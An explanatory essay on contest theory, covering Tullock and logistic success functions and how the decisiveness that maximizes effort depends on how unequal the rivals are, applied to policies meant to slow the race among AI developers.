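# Contest Decisiveness as a Policy Lever: Optimal Design and AI Racing

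## What decisiveness is, and the proposal to lower it

In economics, a contest is a competition in which every side spends effort it cannot recover, and the effort affects who wins a prize. Lawsuits, election campaigns, wars, patent races and football leagues are all contests. In some contests the side that does slightly more almost certainly wins, while in others luck plays a large part and the side that does less still has a good chance. Economists call this property decisiveness (also accuracy, or discriminatory power), and it strongly affects how hard contestants try.

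The companies and governments that develop artificial intelligence (AI) are in a contest too, and many researchers worry that the competition pushes them to move faster than is safe. One proposal is to slow them down by making the contest less decisive. If a small lead no longer brought most of the reward, each developer would have less reason to hurry. A government might try this by requiring developers to share their research, or by giving many of them access to the same computing power. Whether either measure would slow the race is hard to predict, partly because the predicted effect differs in theory between equal and unequal rivals, and partly because both measures change more than decisiveness.

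### Turning effort into a chance of winning

The textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests* models every contest as competition for a prize, such as public office or a patent, through effort, such as campaign or research spending. A contest success function turns everyone's efforts into chances of winning. Each contestant's payoff is the value of the prize times the chance of winning it, minus the cost of the effort. If the prize is divisible, the function can give shares of it instead of chances, and the incentives stay the same, so the theory still applies if several AI companies end up dividing the market.

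The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the most common success function in 1980. If one side's effort is x and its rival's is y, the first side's chance is

xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ)

where r is decisiveness. Suppose one side spends 60 and the other 40. At r = 1 the bigger spender wins with a probability of 60 percent, which is simply its share of the total. At r = 0.5 the figure is 55 percent, at r = 2 it is 69 percent, and at r = 10 it is 98 percent.

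In the Tullock contest only the ratio of efforts matters. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, argued for an alternative in which the difference matters. In this logistic contest the first side's chance is

1 / (1 + exp(m × (y − x)))

where m is decisiveness. With m = 0.04, a side that spends 60 against 40 wins 69 percent of the time, and so does a side that spends 1,060 against 1,040. A Tullock contest with r = 1 would make the second pairing nearly a coin toss.

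The two formulas differ most when efforts are small. In a Tullock contest, a side that makes no effort is certain to lose to a rival that makes any. Mutual inaction therefore can't last, because either side could take the whole prize with a token effort. In a logistic contest, an inactive side keeps some chance of winning. Hirshleifer gives the example of a prize of 100 and m = 0.04. When neither side is making an effort, the first unit of effort raises the chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth 1, exactly what the unit costs, so neither side has a reason to start. A policy that lowers decisiveness without eliminating it could therefore end effort entirely in a logistic contest, but would only reduce it in a Tullock contest.

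Both formulas have the same two extremes. At zero decisiveness the contest is a lottery that ignores effort, and nobody who understands this spends anything. As decisiveness grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest effort is certain to win and the losers don't get theirs back. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, explain the cases in between as the result of luck. Each side's performance combines its effort with luck, and the better performance wins. The logistic formula follows if luck is added to effort and has one statistical pattern, and Tullock's follows if luck multiplies effort and has another. In both, more luck means lower decisiveness.

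In a technology race, part of that luck lies in the research. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) associates low decisiveness with searching a wide space of ideas, and high decisiveness with developing a new version of an existing technology. Its example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a critical mass ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how far extra investment would advance a country. By 1942 the range had narrowed, and a country with more resources could turn them into a lead much more easily.

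Decisiveness also depends on what happens after someone arrives first. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the logistic formula to the dates on which AI labs reach a very advanced system, and writes decisiveness as κ. A middling κ describes a market where the first arrival has an advantage but customers can switch to a later model. Gan uses 0.075 per month, which gives a lab one year ahead of two level rivals a 55 percent chance of winning the commercial prize, against one third if all three were level. Gan chose this value to make the labs in the model race at an assumed speed, rather than measuring it.

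Most of the theory concerns contests whose organizers can set decisiveness directly. *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players* (Sahm, 2022) lists ways they do this, including the number of jurors in a trial, the size of the ball in table tennis and the rules for breaking ties in soccer. AI development has no such organizer, so a government would have to change decisiveness indirectly, by acting on whatever makes a research lead hard to catch or profitable to hold.

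### Two equal rivals and a prize of 100

The simplest argument for lowering decisiveness comes from a Tullock contest between two equal rivals. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to each, and each unit of effort costs 1. A contestant keeps adding effort until the last unit raises its expected winnings by 1. When both sides spend the same amount x, one more unit raises a side's expected winnings by 25r / x. Setting this equal to 1 gives x = 25r, so the two sides together spend 50r.

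| Decisiveness (r) | Effort per side | Total effort | Prize value left after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 75 |
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Above 2 | 50 on average | 100 on average | 0 on average |

Each side wins half the time in every row because both put in equal effort. Both contestants would be better off at r = 0.5 than at r = 2, but neither can get this benefit by cutting its own effort while r stays at 2, because it would probably lose the prize to the other.

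The last row needs explaining because the formula would give a total effort of 150 at r = 3, more than the prize is worth. Tullock took this "over-dissipation" seriously, but *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) showed that it does not happen in equilibrium. A contestant who expected to lose money would do better to spend nothing, and if one side spent nothing, the other would cut its own effort to almost nothing, so no fixed pair of efforts is stable. Each side instead varies its effort unpredictably, and their total effort on average equals the value of the prize. Cutting decisiveness from 10 to 3 would therefore not reduce average total effort between equals. Effort starts to fall only when r drops below 2, and then falls in proportion to r.

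All of this assumes equal rivals. When one side is stronger, more decisiveness raises effort only up to a point and then lowers it.

### What effort means in an AI race

In the textbook example, effort is money, and each side holds back because of the cost. AI developers spend money too. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. But the worry about racing is mainly about speed and what developers give up to gain it.

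Models of AI races measure effort in different ways. Gan measures it as the share of a lab's computing power that goes into capability research, which means training stronger models. The rest serves customers or goes into safety research, and at full speed the split is 50 percent for capability, 45 for customers and 5 for safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (a full race). Emery-Xu and colleagues let two states choose a level of safety. Each unit of safety lowers a state's performance in the race by one unit, so effort in this model is the safety a state gives up. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, the technology works with a probability of 80 percent and otherwise causes a disaster that hits both states.

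Financial costs don't restrain the competitors in any of these models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, speed has no direct cost, and if the firms hold back, it is because a disaster would end both firms' profits. The figure of 50 times r therefore does not apply to AI, although the basic incentive does. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that a state will be reluctant to cut corners if doing so adds little to its chance of winning.

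Most people who design contests want more effort. The organizer of a qualifying tournament, in one of Sahm's examples, wants intense competition because it attracts spectators and sponsors. A political party choosing its candidate wants less, because money spent on the nomination fight can't go to the main campaign. A government worried about AI is in a similar position to the party. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would shorten the time available for alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and pull resources away from safety research. The developers cannot easily fix this themselves. Each company can slow its own pace, as *Who Can Say No?* points out, but one that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer.

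A government's case for wanting less speed still depends on safety research advancing in the meantime. In Gan's model, delay is useful because this research gives each new level of capability better protection when it arrives. If safety researchers learned nothing, going slowly would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and even labs acting together would have no reason to slow down. A government would also want at least as much safety work as before, but the basic theory has only one kind of "effort" and so can't separate safety work from speed.

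### Four other ways to change the incentive

Decisiveness is one of five things a government could alter. It could also shrink the prize, for instance with a tax on the winner's profits, or handicap one side, as export controls on advanced chips do. It could change the number of contestants by allowing or blocking mergers, or change the cost of effort with a tax on computing power. These changes have different effects in the example with a prize of 100, which starts at r = 1 with two equal rivals spending 50 in total.

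| Change | Total effort | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Halve decisiveness (r = 0.5) | 25 | Each side still wins half the time |
| Halve the prize | 25 | The winner gets less |
| Count one side's effort three times over | 37.5 | The favored side wins 75 percent of the time |
| Add a third equal contestant | 67 | Each side wins a third of the time |
| Double the cost of each unit of effort | 25 units | The two sides still pay 50 |

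In the formula that Jia and colleagues give, a handicap puts a separate weight on each side's effort and leaves r unchanged. It lowers effort between equals, but by favoring one side, which a cut in decisiveness does not do here. Between unequal rivals, a handicap on the stronger one can raise effort, because it makes the contest closer. The last row shows that spending can be a misleading measure of a policy's effect. A tax that doubled the price of computing power would halve the amount the contestants bought without changing what they spent, so someone who tracked only their budgets would conclude that the tax had failed.

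If AI companies slow down after a new law, an observer may not be able to tell from their pace alone whether the law made the contest less decisive or just less lucrative. In Gan's model of three labs, halving decisiveness cuts the share of computing power used for capability research from 50 percent to about 8 percent. Halving the prize's share of the industry's value, with decisiveness unchanged, has the same effect, because for a given number of labs the strength of the contest depends only on the two multiplied together. Going from three labs to two cuts the research share to 11 percent.

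### Compulsory sharing and common computing power

Real policies tend to pull several of these levers at once, as do both proposals for calming the AI race. Compulsory sharing would require developers to pass research findings to their rivals. In the ideal version that Gan analyzes, every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so no lab can get ahead and each has the same chance of the prize whatever it does, which has the same effect as zero decisiveness. But sharing also changes who bears the danger. Each lab's research now moves all the labs forward, so each has to take into account all the risk its own work adds, instead of only part of it. Some of the slowdown in the model comes from this second change.

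Common access to computing power would let many developers or researchers use the same machines. The United States has a small version in the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation provided $35 million for a new NAIRR operations center in September 2026, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a much larger version, in which the United States and its allies would pool money to build joint infrastructure for training the most advanced models.

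Such programs may not lower decisiveness. Public machines make effort cheaper for those who could not otherwise afford it, and they may bring new contestants into the race. Both changes raise total effort in the example with a prize of 100. A pooled allied project could lower total effort by reducing the number of separate contestants, but only if its members gave up their own projects. The 2025 proposal allows national projects to continue alongside it.

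## Theory: the decisiveness that maximizes effort between unequal rivals

Making a contest less decisive can raise total effort when the rivals are unequal, whereas between equal rivals it lowers total effort or leaves it unchanged. In 2001 the International Table Tennis Federation shortened games from 21 points to 11. One reason, according to *Punishment and Accuracy Level in Contests* (Wang 2010), was that China was so dominant that other teams had little incentive to prepare. A shorter game leaves more to luck, and if the other teams then trained harder, the Chinese team might have to train harder too.

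Too much luck would remove everyone's reason to train, so an intermediate amount draws the most effort. Several economists worked on parts of this problem from 2004 on, and Sahm combined their results into a complete answer for a Tullock contest between two unequal contestants.

### Efforts when both sides compete

Suppose each unit of effort costs 1, and the prize is worth 1 to the stronger side and ω to the weaker side, where ω is between 0 and 1 and measures relative strength. The same setup covers a cost disadvantage, because a side whose effort costs twice as much chooses the same effort as one that values the prize half as much.

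Let p be the stronger side's chance of winning. If it spends x, one more unit of effort raises p by r × p × (1 − p) / x. The stronger side stops adding effort when this gain is worth 1, the cost of the unit. The weaker side does the same calculation with its own effort, y, and a prize worth only ω. The two efforts are therefore

x = r × p × (1 − p)

y = ω × r × p × (1 − p)

The weaker side spends the fraction ω of what the stronger side spends, whatever the value of r. Putting this ratio into Tullock's formula gives p = 1 / (1 + ωʳ), and adding the two efforts gives total effort, R:

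R = rωʳ(1 + ω) / (1 + ωʳ)²

When the rivals are equal, ω is 1 and the formula reduces to r / 2, which matches the 50r in the earlier example, where the prize was 100.

The same total can be written as (1 + ω) × r × p(1 − p), which shows why effort can fall as r rises. A higher r strengthens the incentive to exert effort, because each extra percent of effort moves the odds further. But total effort also depends on p(1 − p), which measures how close the contest is. It peaks at 0.25 when each side wins half the time and shrinks as the outcome becomes more predictable. Between equals it stays at 0.25, so effort grows in proportion to r. If the rivals are unequal, a higher r makes the contest more lopsided for the same ratio of efforts, so p(1 − p) falls.

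If the weaker side values the prize a tenth as much as the stronger side does, doubling r from 0.5 to 1 cuts the weaker side's chance of winning from 24 to 9 percent and p(1 − p), the measure of closeness, from 0.183 to 0.083. Total effort falls because closeness drops by more than half while r only doubles.

Economists call this the discouragement effect. The weaker side cuts its effort because trying harder barely improves its poor chances, and the stronger side can then relax. Wang shows that, for a fixed r, the stronger side works harder when the weaker side improves, but the weaker side eases off when the stronger side improves. A policy that helps only the weaker side, such as giving it cheap computing power, would therefore make both sides try harder in this model.

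### When the weaker side stays out

The formula for R works only while the weaker side can expect at least to break even. Its expected profit is ω(1 − p)(1 − rp), which turns negative once rp is more than 1. The highest r at which both sides still choose a fixed effort is called r̄, and it solves

r̄ = 1 + ω^r̄

r̄ is close to 2 for nearly equal rivals and close to 1 for very unequal ones. Below r̄, the equilibrium is pure, meaning neither side randomizes.

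Between r̄ and 2 the equilibrium is "semi-mixed". The stronger side still chooses one fixed effort, but the weaker side sometimes competes and sometimes stays out. At ω = 0.5 and r = 1.5, for example, the stronger side spends 0.265. The weaker side competes 79 percent of the time, spends 0.167 when it does, and breaks even on average. In this region, Wang's formula for expected total effort, with strength expressed as ω, is

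R = ω(1 + ω)(1 − 1/r) / (r − 1)^(1/r)

This always falls as r rises, because the weaker side stays out more often.

Above 2, both sides randomize, and their average efforts are the same as in an all-pay auction. The weaker side never spends more than ω, the most the prize is worth to it, so the stronger side has no reason to spend more than ω either. The stronger side's effort averages ω / 2. The weaker side stays out with probability 1 − ω and averages ω² / 2, which makes the total

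R = ω(1 + ω) / 2

Since r doesn't appear in this formula, a contest with r = 3 draws as much effort as one with r = 100. The result rests on *Rent seeking and rent dissipation* (Alcalde and Dahm, 2010), which showed that a broad class of contests has an equilibrium with the all-pay auction's payoffs.

Wang could not rule out other equilibria above r̄, in which total effort might have differed. Ewerhart (2017), in *Revenue ranking of optimally biased contests*, proved that the equilibrium is unique for every r up to 2. *On the uniqueness of the mixed equilibrium in the Tullock contest* (2024) proves that the two-player contest has exactly one equilibrium in randomized strategies, so the predicted efforts don't depend on which equilibrium the rivals reach.

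### Where total effort peaks

Total effort is continuous at both boundaries. It falls as r rises from r̄ to 2 and then stays flat, so the r that maximizes it must be r̄ or lower. Nti (2004), in *Maximum efforts in contests with asymmetric valuations*, had already found the maximum within the pure-strategy region.

Setting the slope of R to zero gives a condition on ωʳ alone, which holds when ωʳ is about 0.214. At that point the stronger side's odds of winning are 4.68 to 1, and the weaker side wins about 18 percent of the time. If r rises further, effort falls because the contest becomes less close, and this outweighs the sharper incentive.

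Whether a contest reaches this point inside the pure region depends on how unequal the rivals are. When ω is below about 0.28, it does, and the best r is 1.543/ln(1/ω). When ω is above about 0.28, the weaker side starts staying out before its chance of winning drops to 18 percent, so the best r is r̄. The switch between the two cases comes at r ≈ 1.21. In both cases, the best r falls as the rivals become more unequal.

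| Relative strength (ω) | Best r | Total effort at the best r | Total effort at r = 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.83 | 0.859 | 0.855 |
| 0.75 | 1.63 | 0.674 | 0.656 |
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 0.416 | 0.375 |
| 0.28 | 1.21 | 0.225 | 0.179 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.107 | 0.055 |
| 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.049 | 0.005 |

The best r draws more effort than the all-pay auction in every row. Mealem and Nitzan, in *Contest effort*, report that they and Epstein proved this in 2013 for any difference in valuations. Fang had shown in 2002 that r = 1 is enough to beat the all-pay auction if the stronger side values the prize at least 2.41 times as much as the weaker side does. At ω = 0.1 the best r draws almost twice as much effort as the all-pay auction. At ω = 0.9 the all-pay auction draws only half a percent less than the best r, so for most purposes the theory for equal rivals is good enough when rivals are this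 close.

A designer may care only about the winner's effort, for example if only the winning design gets built. Sahm finds that the winner's expected effort also follows an inverted U, peaking at the same r as total effort or slightly higher. At ω = 0.1 it peaks at an r of about 0.76, compared with 0.67 for total effort.

### A moderate gap and a large one

Two cases show how much the gap matters. The weaker side values the prize half as much as the stronger side in the first (ω = 0.5) and a tenth as much in the second (ω = 0.1).

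| Decisiveness (r) | Total effort, ω = 0.5 | Total effort, ω = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.093 | 0.063 |
| 0.5 | 0.182 | 0.100 |
| 0.67 | 0.238 | 0.107 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.091 |
| 1.38 | 0.416 | 0.061 |
| 2 or more | 0.375 | 0.055 |

If a government cuts r from 1 to 0.5, total effort falls by 45 percent with the moderate gap but rises by 10 percent with the large gap. A cut from 2 to 1 lowers effort by 11 percent with the moderate gap and raises it by 65 percent with the large gap. Even with the moderate gap, a smaller cut from 2 to 1.38 raises effort.

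Most of the increase comes from the stronger side. With ω = 0.1, it spends 0.05 on average in an all-pay auction and 0.097 at the r that maximizes effort. The weaker side spends a tenth as much in both cases. In a technology race with a clear leader, the leader would therefore do most of the extra racing after a cut in decisiveness, because its lead would protect it less.

The two sides would also disagree about such a cut if the stronger side's lead were large. Wang finds that, in the pure region, the weaker side's expected profit always falls as r rises. The stronger side also prefers a low r when its lead is small, because the savings on effort matter more than the lost chance of winning, but it prefers a high r when its lead is large. With ω = 0.1, its expected profit is 0.67 at r = 0.5, 0.83 at r = 1 and 0.90 in an all-pay auction. A dominant developer would therefore have a commercial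 reason to oppose a measure that close competitors might all welcome.

### Handicapping the stronger side

So far the rules have treated both sides alike. A designer who can also handicap the stronger side no longer faces the inverted U. Suppose the rules multiply the weaker side's effort by 1/ω before comparing it with the stronger side's. The weaker side still spends the fraction ω of what its rival spends, but the multiplier exactly makes up for this, and each side wins half the time. Closeness, p(1 − p), is then 0.25 whatever the value of r, and total effort is

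R = r(1 + ω) / 4

With the best handicap, total effort rises steadily until r reaches 2, where it equals the average of the two valuations. An all-pay auction with the best handicap produces no more effort than this, according to Mealem and Nitzan. Ewerhart proved that, in general, a designer who can handicap the contestants and wants the most effort prefers a more decisive contest.

| Decisiveness (r), with ω = 0.1 | Total effort, no handicap | Total effort, full handicap |
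|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.138 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.275 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 0.550 |

A handicap can therefore reverse the effect of decisiveness on effort. With ω = 0.1, cutting decisiveness from 2 to 1 raises effort if the rules are neutral but halves it if they fully offset the stronger side's advantage. If a government that wanted less racing first held back the leader until the rivals were level, effort would jump, but a later cut in decisiveness would reliably reduce it.

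Besides using direct handicaps, a designer can level a contest by taxing the prize if the stronger side wins and adding to it if the weaker side does, with the expected payments summing to zero. Mealem and Nitzan show that the best such scheme also raises total effort in an all-pay auction to the average valuation. The case for leveling also holds when contestants don't know exactly what the prize is worth. In *Selective Disclosure and Scoring Bias in Contests*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2023) let a designer choose both the scoring rule and how much to reveal about the prize's value. Total effort is always highest when both sides get the same information and the scoring rule offsets the initial inequality.

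Nti also found that if a designer has complete freedom over the rules, the contest that maximizes effort is equivalent to an all-pay auction with a reserve price, a minimum effort below which nobody gets the prize. If the minimum is just under 1, the stronger side will still meet it, because it values the prize at 1 and can win for certain. Total effort is then almost 1, more than any handicap alone can draw, and the weaker side contributes nothing. Outside formal competitions, however, few designers can withhold the prize when everyone falls short.

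### More than two contestants

AI development has more than two serious competitors, and the theory becomes less complete as the number grows. The main difficulty is that some contestants may not compete, and changing the rules can change who does.

*Effort Maximization in Asymmetric N-Person Contest Games* (Franke, Kanzow and colleagues, 2009) gives an example with r = 1 and four contestants whose costs per unit of effort differ. All four compete when the costs are 2, 3, 3.5 and 4, but the fourth drops out if its cost rises to 4.5. For a prize worth 1, total effort falls only from 0.240 to 0.235, because the fourth contestant was already exerting little effort.

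They then let the designer weight each contestant's effort separately. As with two contestants, the weights that draw the most effort favor weak contestants. But favoring a very weak contestant weakens the incentives of the strong ones, and past some point this loses more effort than it adds. The best weights therefore leave some contestants with no reason to take part, although at least three stay active if there are three or more to begin with.

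Fu and Wu (2018), in *On the Optimal Design of Lottery Contests*, simplified the calculation of the best weights by first choosing each contestant's chance of winning and then finding the weights that produce those chances. Suppose r = 1 and the prize is worth 1 to one contestant and 0.5 to each of two others. Without weights, the strongest contestant wins 60 percent of the time and total effort is 0.40. The best weights cut that contestant's chance to 40 percent, give the others 30 percent each and raise total effort to 0.45. Unlike in the two-player case, the best weights do not make the contest completely even. They would also exclude a fourth contestant who valued the prize at 0.2 or less.

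Fu and Wu show that, when the designer can set the weights, r = 1 draws at least as much effort as any lower r, for any number of contestants. Franke, Kanzow and colleagues, in *Lottery versus all-pay auction contests*, compare the lottery (r = 1) with the all-pay auction when both have the best weights, and find that the all-pay auction draws more total effort. It puts extreme pressure on a few active contestants, while the lottery keeps more of them competing, but less fiercely. Both findings agree with Ewerhart's ranking for two players, in which more decisiveness draws more effort when handicaps are available.

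Without handicaps, less is certain. Fang's result carries over, since a contest with r = 1 can draw more effort than an all-pay auction among several unequal contestants, so more decisiveness doesn't always mean more effort in larger groups. A full curve like Sahm's is harder to obtain. Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, proved that the equilibrium is unique when every contestant's effort has decreasing returns, which in a Tullock contest means an r below 1. But Fu and Wu point out that there is generally no explicit formula for the efforts unless r is exactly 1. When r is above 1, even identical contestants are hard to predict. Ewerhart (2025), in *On asymmetric equilibria in rent-seeking contests with strictly increasing returns*, studies equilibria in which contestants with the same valuation behave differently.

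### Competing on several fronts

Technology companies rarely compete on a single measure. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) models two rivals who compete in several Tullock contests, or battles, at the same time. Each rival chooses how much effort to put into each battle, and the prize depends on how many battles each one wins. The paper's example is the competition between General Electric and Pratt & Whitney to supply fighter engines to the US Air Force, which judged them on capability, readiness and support, lifetime cost, and the adequacy of their programs.

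A contest made up of many battles can be very decisive even if luck plays a large part in each one. A side with a 60 percent chance of winning each battle wins a majority of seven battles 71 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 battles about 98 percent of the time. A policy that made each comparison between rivals less decisive might therefore have little effect on the contest as a whole if there were enough comparisons.

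This averaging also limits the theory. When the rules are neutral, Fan and colleagues can guarantee a single, pure equilibrium for every way of awarding the prize and every cost gap only if r in each battle is at most 1/k, where k is half the number of battles, rounded up. With seven battles, k is 4 and the limit is 0.25. If the rules can favor a named rival, the limit is 1 divided by the number of battles, or about 0.14 with seven battles. Above these limits, a very weak rival may prefer to withdraw, although particular rules can still produce a pure equilibrium.

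Within the limits, the paper finds which ways of awarding the prize draw the most effort. Total effort is proportional to the expected gain from turning one lost battle into a win, so the designer should make the prize depend on the battle counts that are most likely to arise. With equal rivals and an odd number of battles, the whole prize should go to whoever wins the majority. If one rival is much stronger, a narrow majority is unlikely, so a neutral designer should award the whole prize only for a clear victory and otherwise split it equally. The weaker side can then hope for a draw, which the stronger side has to keep working to avoid. The Air Force split its fiscal 1985 order, giving 75 percent to General Electric, but it did so at its own discretion and not under a rule of this kind.

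A designer who can favor a particular rival should instead give the weaker side a head start in wins. For example, if there are seven battles and the stronger side has a 70 percent chance of winning each, it should need five wins to get the prize. The best neutral rule draws only 59 percent as much effort in that case.

Differences this large appear only between very unequal rivals. With seven battles and r at its neutral limit of 0.25, a split prize draws more effort than simple majority only when the weaker side's costs exceed about 24 times the stronger side's. For an odd number of battles, neutral rules draw at least as much effort as a head start if r is within the stricter limit and the cost ratio is at most 7.39. The model therefore gives little reason to depart from simple majority between rivals of roughly similar strength, provided that luck plays a large enough part in each battle.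 Fan and colleagues leave optimal prizes in more decisive battles to future research.

### Placing a real contest on the curve

The theorems for two contestants show whether effort rises or falls, if r and ω are known. They also assume that each side knows the other's strength and chooses its effort once. None of them gives a value of r for a real contest. Wang treats r as the organizer's choice, but the AI race has no organizer.

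It can be hard to tell even whether a rule change makes a contest more or less decisive. In October 2000, the year before it shortened table tennis games, the Federation replaced the 38-millimeter ball with a 40-millimeter one. Sahm describes this as a way to slow the game and reduce the role of chance, which would make it more decisive. Fu and Wu describe it as an attempt to limit Chinese players' dominance, which suggests a less decisive game. Table tennis at least has thousands of recorded matches that could help resolve the question.

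In principle, r can be measured as the percentage by which a side's odds of winning rise when its effort rises by 1 percent. Estimating it would require records of what each side spent and who won in many contests under similar conditions. Lawsuits and sports seasons can provide these records, but a race to build a particular technology usually happens once, and the companies in it keep much of their spending secret.

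A rougher test uses only the weaker side's chance of winning. If that chance is below 18 percent in a two-player Tullock contest under neutral rules, decisiveness is already above the level that maximizes effort, and a small cut will raise effort or leave it unchanged. If the chance is higher, effort could move either way. A forecaster who gives the trailing side a 10 percent chance and one who gives it 30 percent could therefore disagree about whether a small cut would speed up the race or slow it down.

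## Theory: limiting wasted effort while picking the strongest contestant

If all the effort in a contest is waste, the best level of decisiveness is zero, because drawing the winner by lot gives nobody a reason to exert effort. But a lottery is as likely to reward the weaker side as the stronger one, and most designers care who wins. For example, a political party that wants to limit wasted effort in its nomination fight also wants a candidate who can win the general election.

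A designer who knew which side was stronger could award it the prize without a contest. Bruckner and Sahm (2024), in *Party Politics*, explain why a party might hold one anyway. In their model, the party's board knows how good the applicants are, but only a primary election can prove it to supporters and make the choice legitimate. A government is even less able to appoint a winner among AI companies. At most it can influence how decisive the race is, and Sahm worked out what a designer who controls only that should do.

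### The stronger side's chance of winning

As before, the prize is worth 1 to the stronger side and ω to the weaker side. When both sides choose fixed efforts, the stronger side wins with probability 1 / (1 + ωʳ). The stronger side's probability of winning measures selection quality. It rises with r until r reaches 2, then stays at 1 − ω/2, its value in an all-pay auction.

| Decisiveness (r) | Stronger side's chance, ω = 0.5 | Stronger side's chance, ω = 0.1 |
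|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 76% |
| 1 | 67% | 91% |
| 1.38 | 72% | 94% |
| 2 or more | 75% | 95% |

Even an all-pay auction doesn't guarantee that the stronger side wins, because both sides vary their efforts unpredictably. The weaker side competes with probability ω and wins half the time when it does, so its overall chance of winning is ω/2.

When rivals are closely matched, decisiveness raises the stronger side's chance of winning only slightly. At ω = 0.9, the stronger side wins an all-pay auction 55 percent of the time, only five percentage points more than in a lottery. Together, the two sides exert effort worth 0.855, nearly the whole value of the prize.

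### When more decisiveness brings less effort and better selection

When r is between r̄ and 2, the weaker side sometimes stays out, and a higher r both improves selection and reduces effort.

This happens because the weaker side breaks even on average in this region. Its average spending must therefore equal the value it puts on the prize times its chance of winning, or ω(1 − p). The stronger side still spends 1/ω times as much, which is 1 − p, so total effort is

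R = (1 + ω)(1 − p)

Any rise in p, the stronger side's chance of winning, lowers total effort, R. With ω = 0.5, going from r = 1.38 to r = 2 raises p from 72 to 75 percent and cuts R from 0.416 to 0.375. A designer who dislikes effort has no reason to choose an r in between, and Sahm concludes that such a designer never chooses the semi-mixed region. The organizer of a qualifying tournament, who wants both hard effort and good selection, faces a trade-off in that region and may choose it.

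The range to avoid also extends some way below r̄. Since an all-pay auction gives the best selection, a lower r is worth considering only if it brings less effort than the all-pay auction does. The two are level when

rωʳ(1 + ω) / (1 + ωʳ)² = ω(1 + ω) / 2

Dividing both sides by ω(1 + ω) and rearranging gives

(1 + ωʳ)² = 2rωʳ⁻¹

If r is between the smallest solution to this equation and 2, an all-pay auction would waste less effort than a contest with that r, and would pick the stronger side more often.

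| Relative strength (ω) | Threshold r | Stronger side's chance at the threshold | Stronger side's chance in an all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 54.8% | 55% |
| 0.75 | 1.58 | 61% | 62.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.18 | 69% | 75% |
| 0.28 | 0.67 | 70% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 62% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 52% | 99.5% |

The equation has no simple solution, but r < 2ω is a safe rule of thumb. Closeness, p(1 − p), can't exceed 0.25, so total effort in the pure region is at most r(1 + ω)/4, which is less than the all-pay total whenever r < 2ω. At ω = 0.1 this limit on r is 0.2, almost the exact threshold, while at ω = 0.5 it is 1, somewhat stricter than necessary.

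### A lottery or a fully decisive contest

Which side of the range a designer should choose depends on how much good selection is worth. If every percentage point of selection quality is worth the same, the best choice is one of the extremes, because the average effort spent per point falls as r rises. With ω = 0.5, a contest with r = 0.5 improves selection by 8.6 points over a lottery and uses 0.021 in effort per point. That figure falls to 0.020 at r = 1 and 0.015 in an all-pay auction. The designer should therefore choose the all-pay auction if any of these improvements is worth the effort, and a lottery otherwise.

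One way to value selection is to take the prize's value to the winner and subtract everyone's effort. On average, a lottery leaves (1 + ω)/2 and an all-pay auction leaves 1 − ω, because in the auction the weaker side breaks even and the stronger side keeps the difference between the two valuations. The lottery is better if ω is above one third. With ω = 0.5, the lottery leaves 0.75 and the all-pay auction 0.5. With ω = 0.1, they leave 0.55 and 0.90.

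Bruckner and Sahm find the same pattern with a different objective. In their model, a party's chance in the general election depends on its candidate's quality multiplied by the money left after the primary. The party should make its primary as decisive as possible if the applicants differ enough, and close to random otherwise. They use this result to explain why parties change their procedures abruptly. Germany's conservatives, for example, traditionally chose their candidate for chancellor behind closed doors, then switched to very intense internal competition. A designer who valued early gains in selection quality more than later ones could still prefer an intermediate level of decisiveness.

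A lottery becomes more attractive as the number of equal contestants grows. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives the share of the prize that effort uses up as r(N − 1)/N, for N equal contestants and an r of at most 1. At r = 0.5, this share is 25 percent with two contestants and stays below 50 percent however many join. The paper contrasts this with signaling, in which contestants spend money to prove qualities that others cannot observe. There the share approaches 100 percent as more equal rivals join, because luck does not limit spending.

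In a Tullock contest between equals, the size of the prize doesn't affect the share wasted. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) instead adds luck to effort and assumes that the cost of effort grows with the square of effort, so doubling the prize doubles the share wasted. A race for a growing prize could therefore become more wasteful even if its decisiveness never changed.

### Policies that go only part of the way

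A government is unlikely to reduce decisiveness to zero. Even if AI companies had to share their research, they would still differ in computing power, staff and customers. The threshold shows how far a partial policy would have to lower decisiveness.

Suppose the race starts as an all-pay auction with ω = 0.1. Even a large cut in r, to 0.5, would raise total effort by 83 percent and reduce the stronger side's chance of winning from 95 to 76 percent. Effort would fall below its starting level only once r dropped below about 0.21. To halve effort, the government would need an r of about 0.1, which is nearly a lottery, and the stronger side would win only 56 percent of the time. The task is easier with ω = 0.5, because effort falls below its starting level once r drops below about 1.18 and halves at about 0.52.

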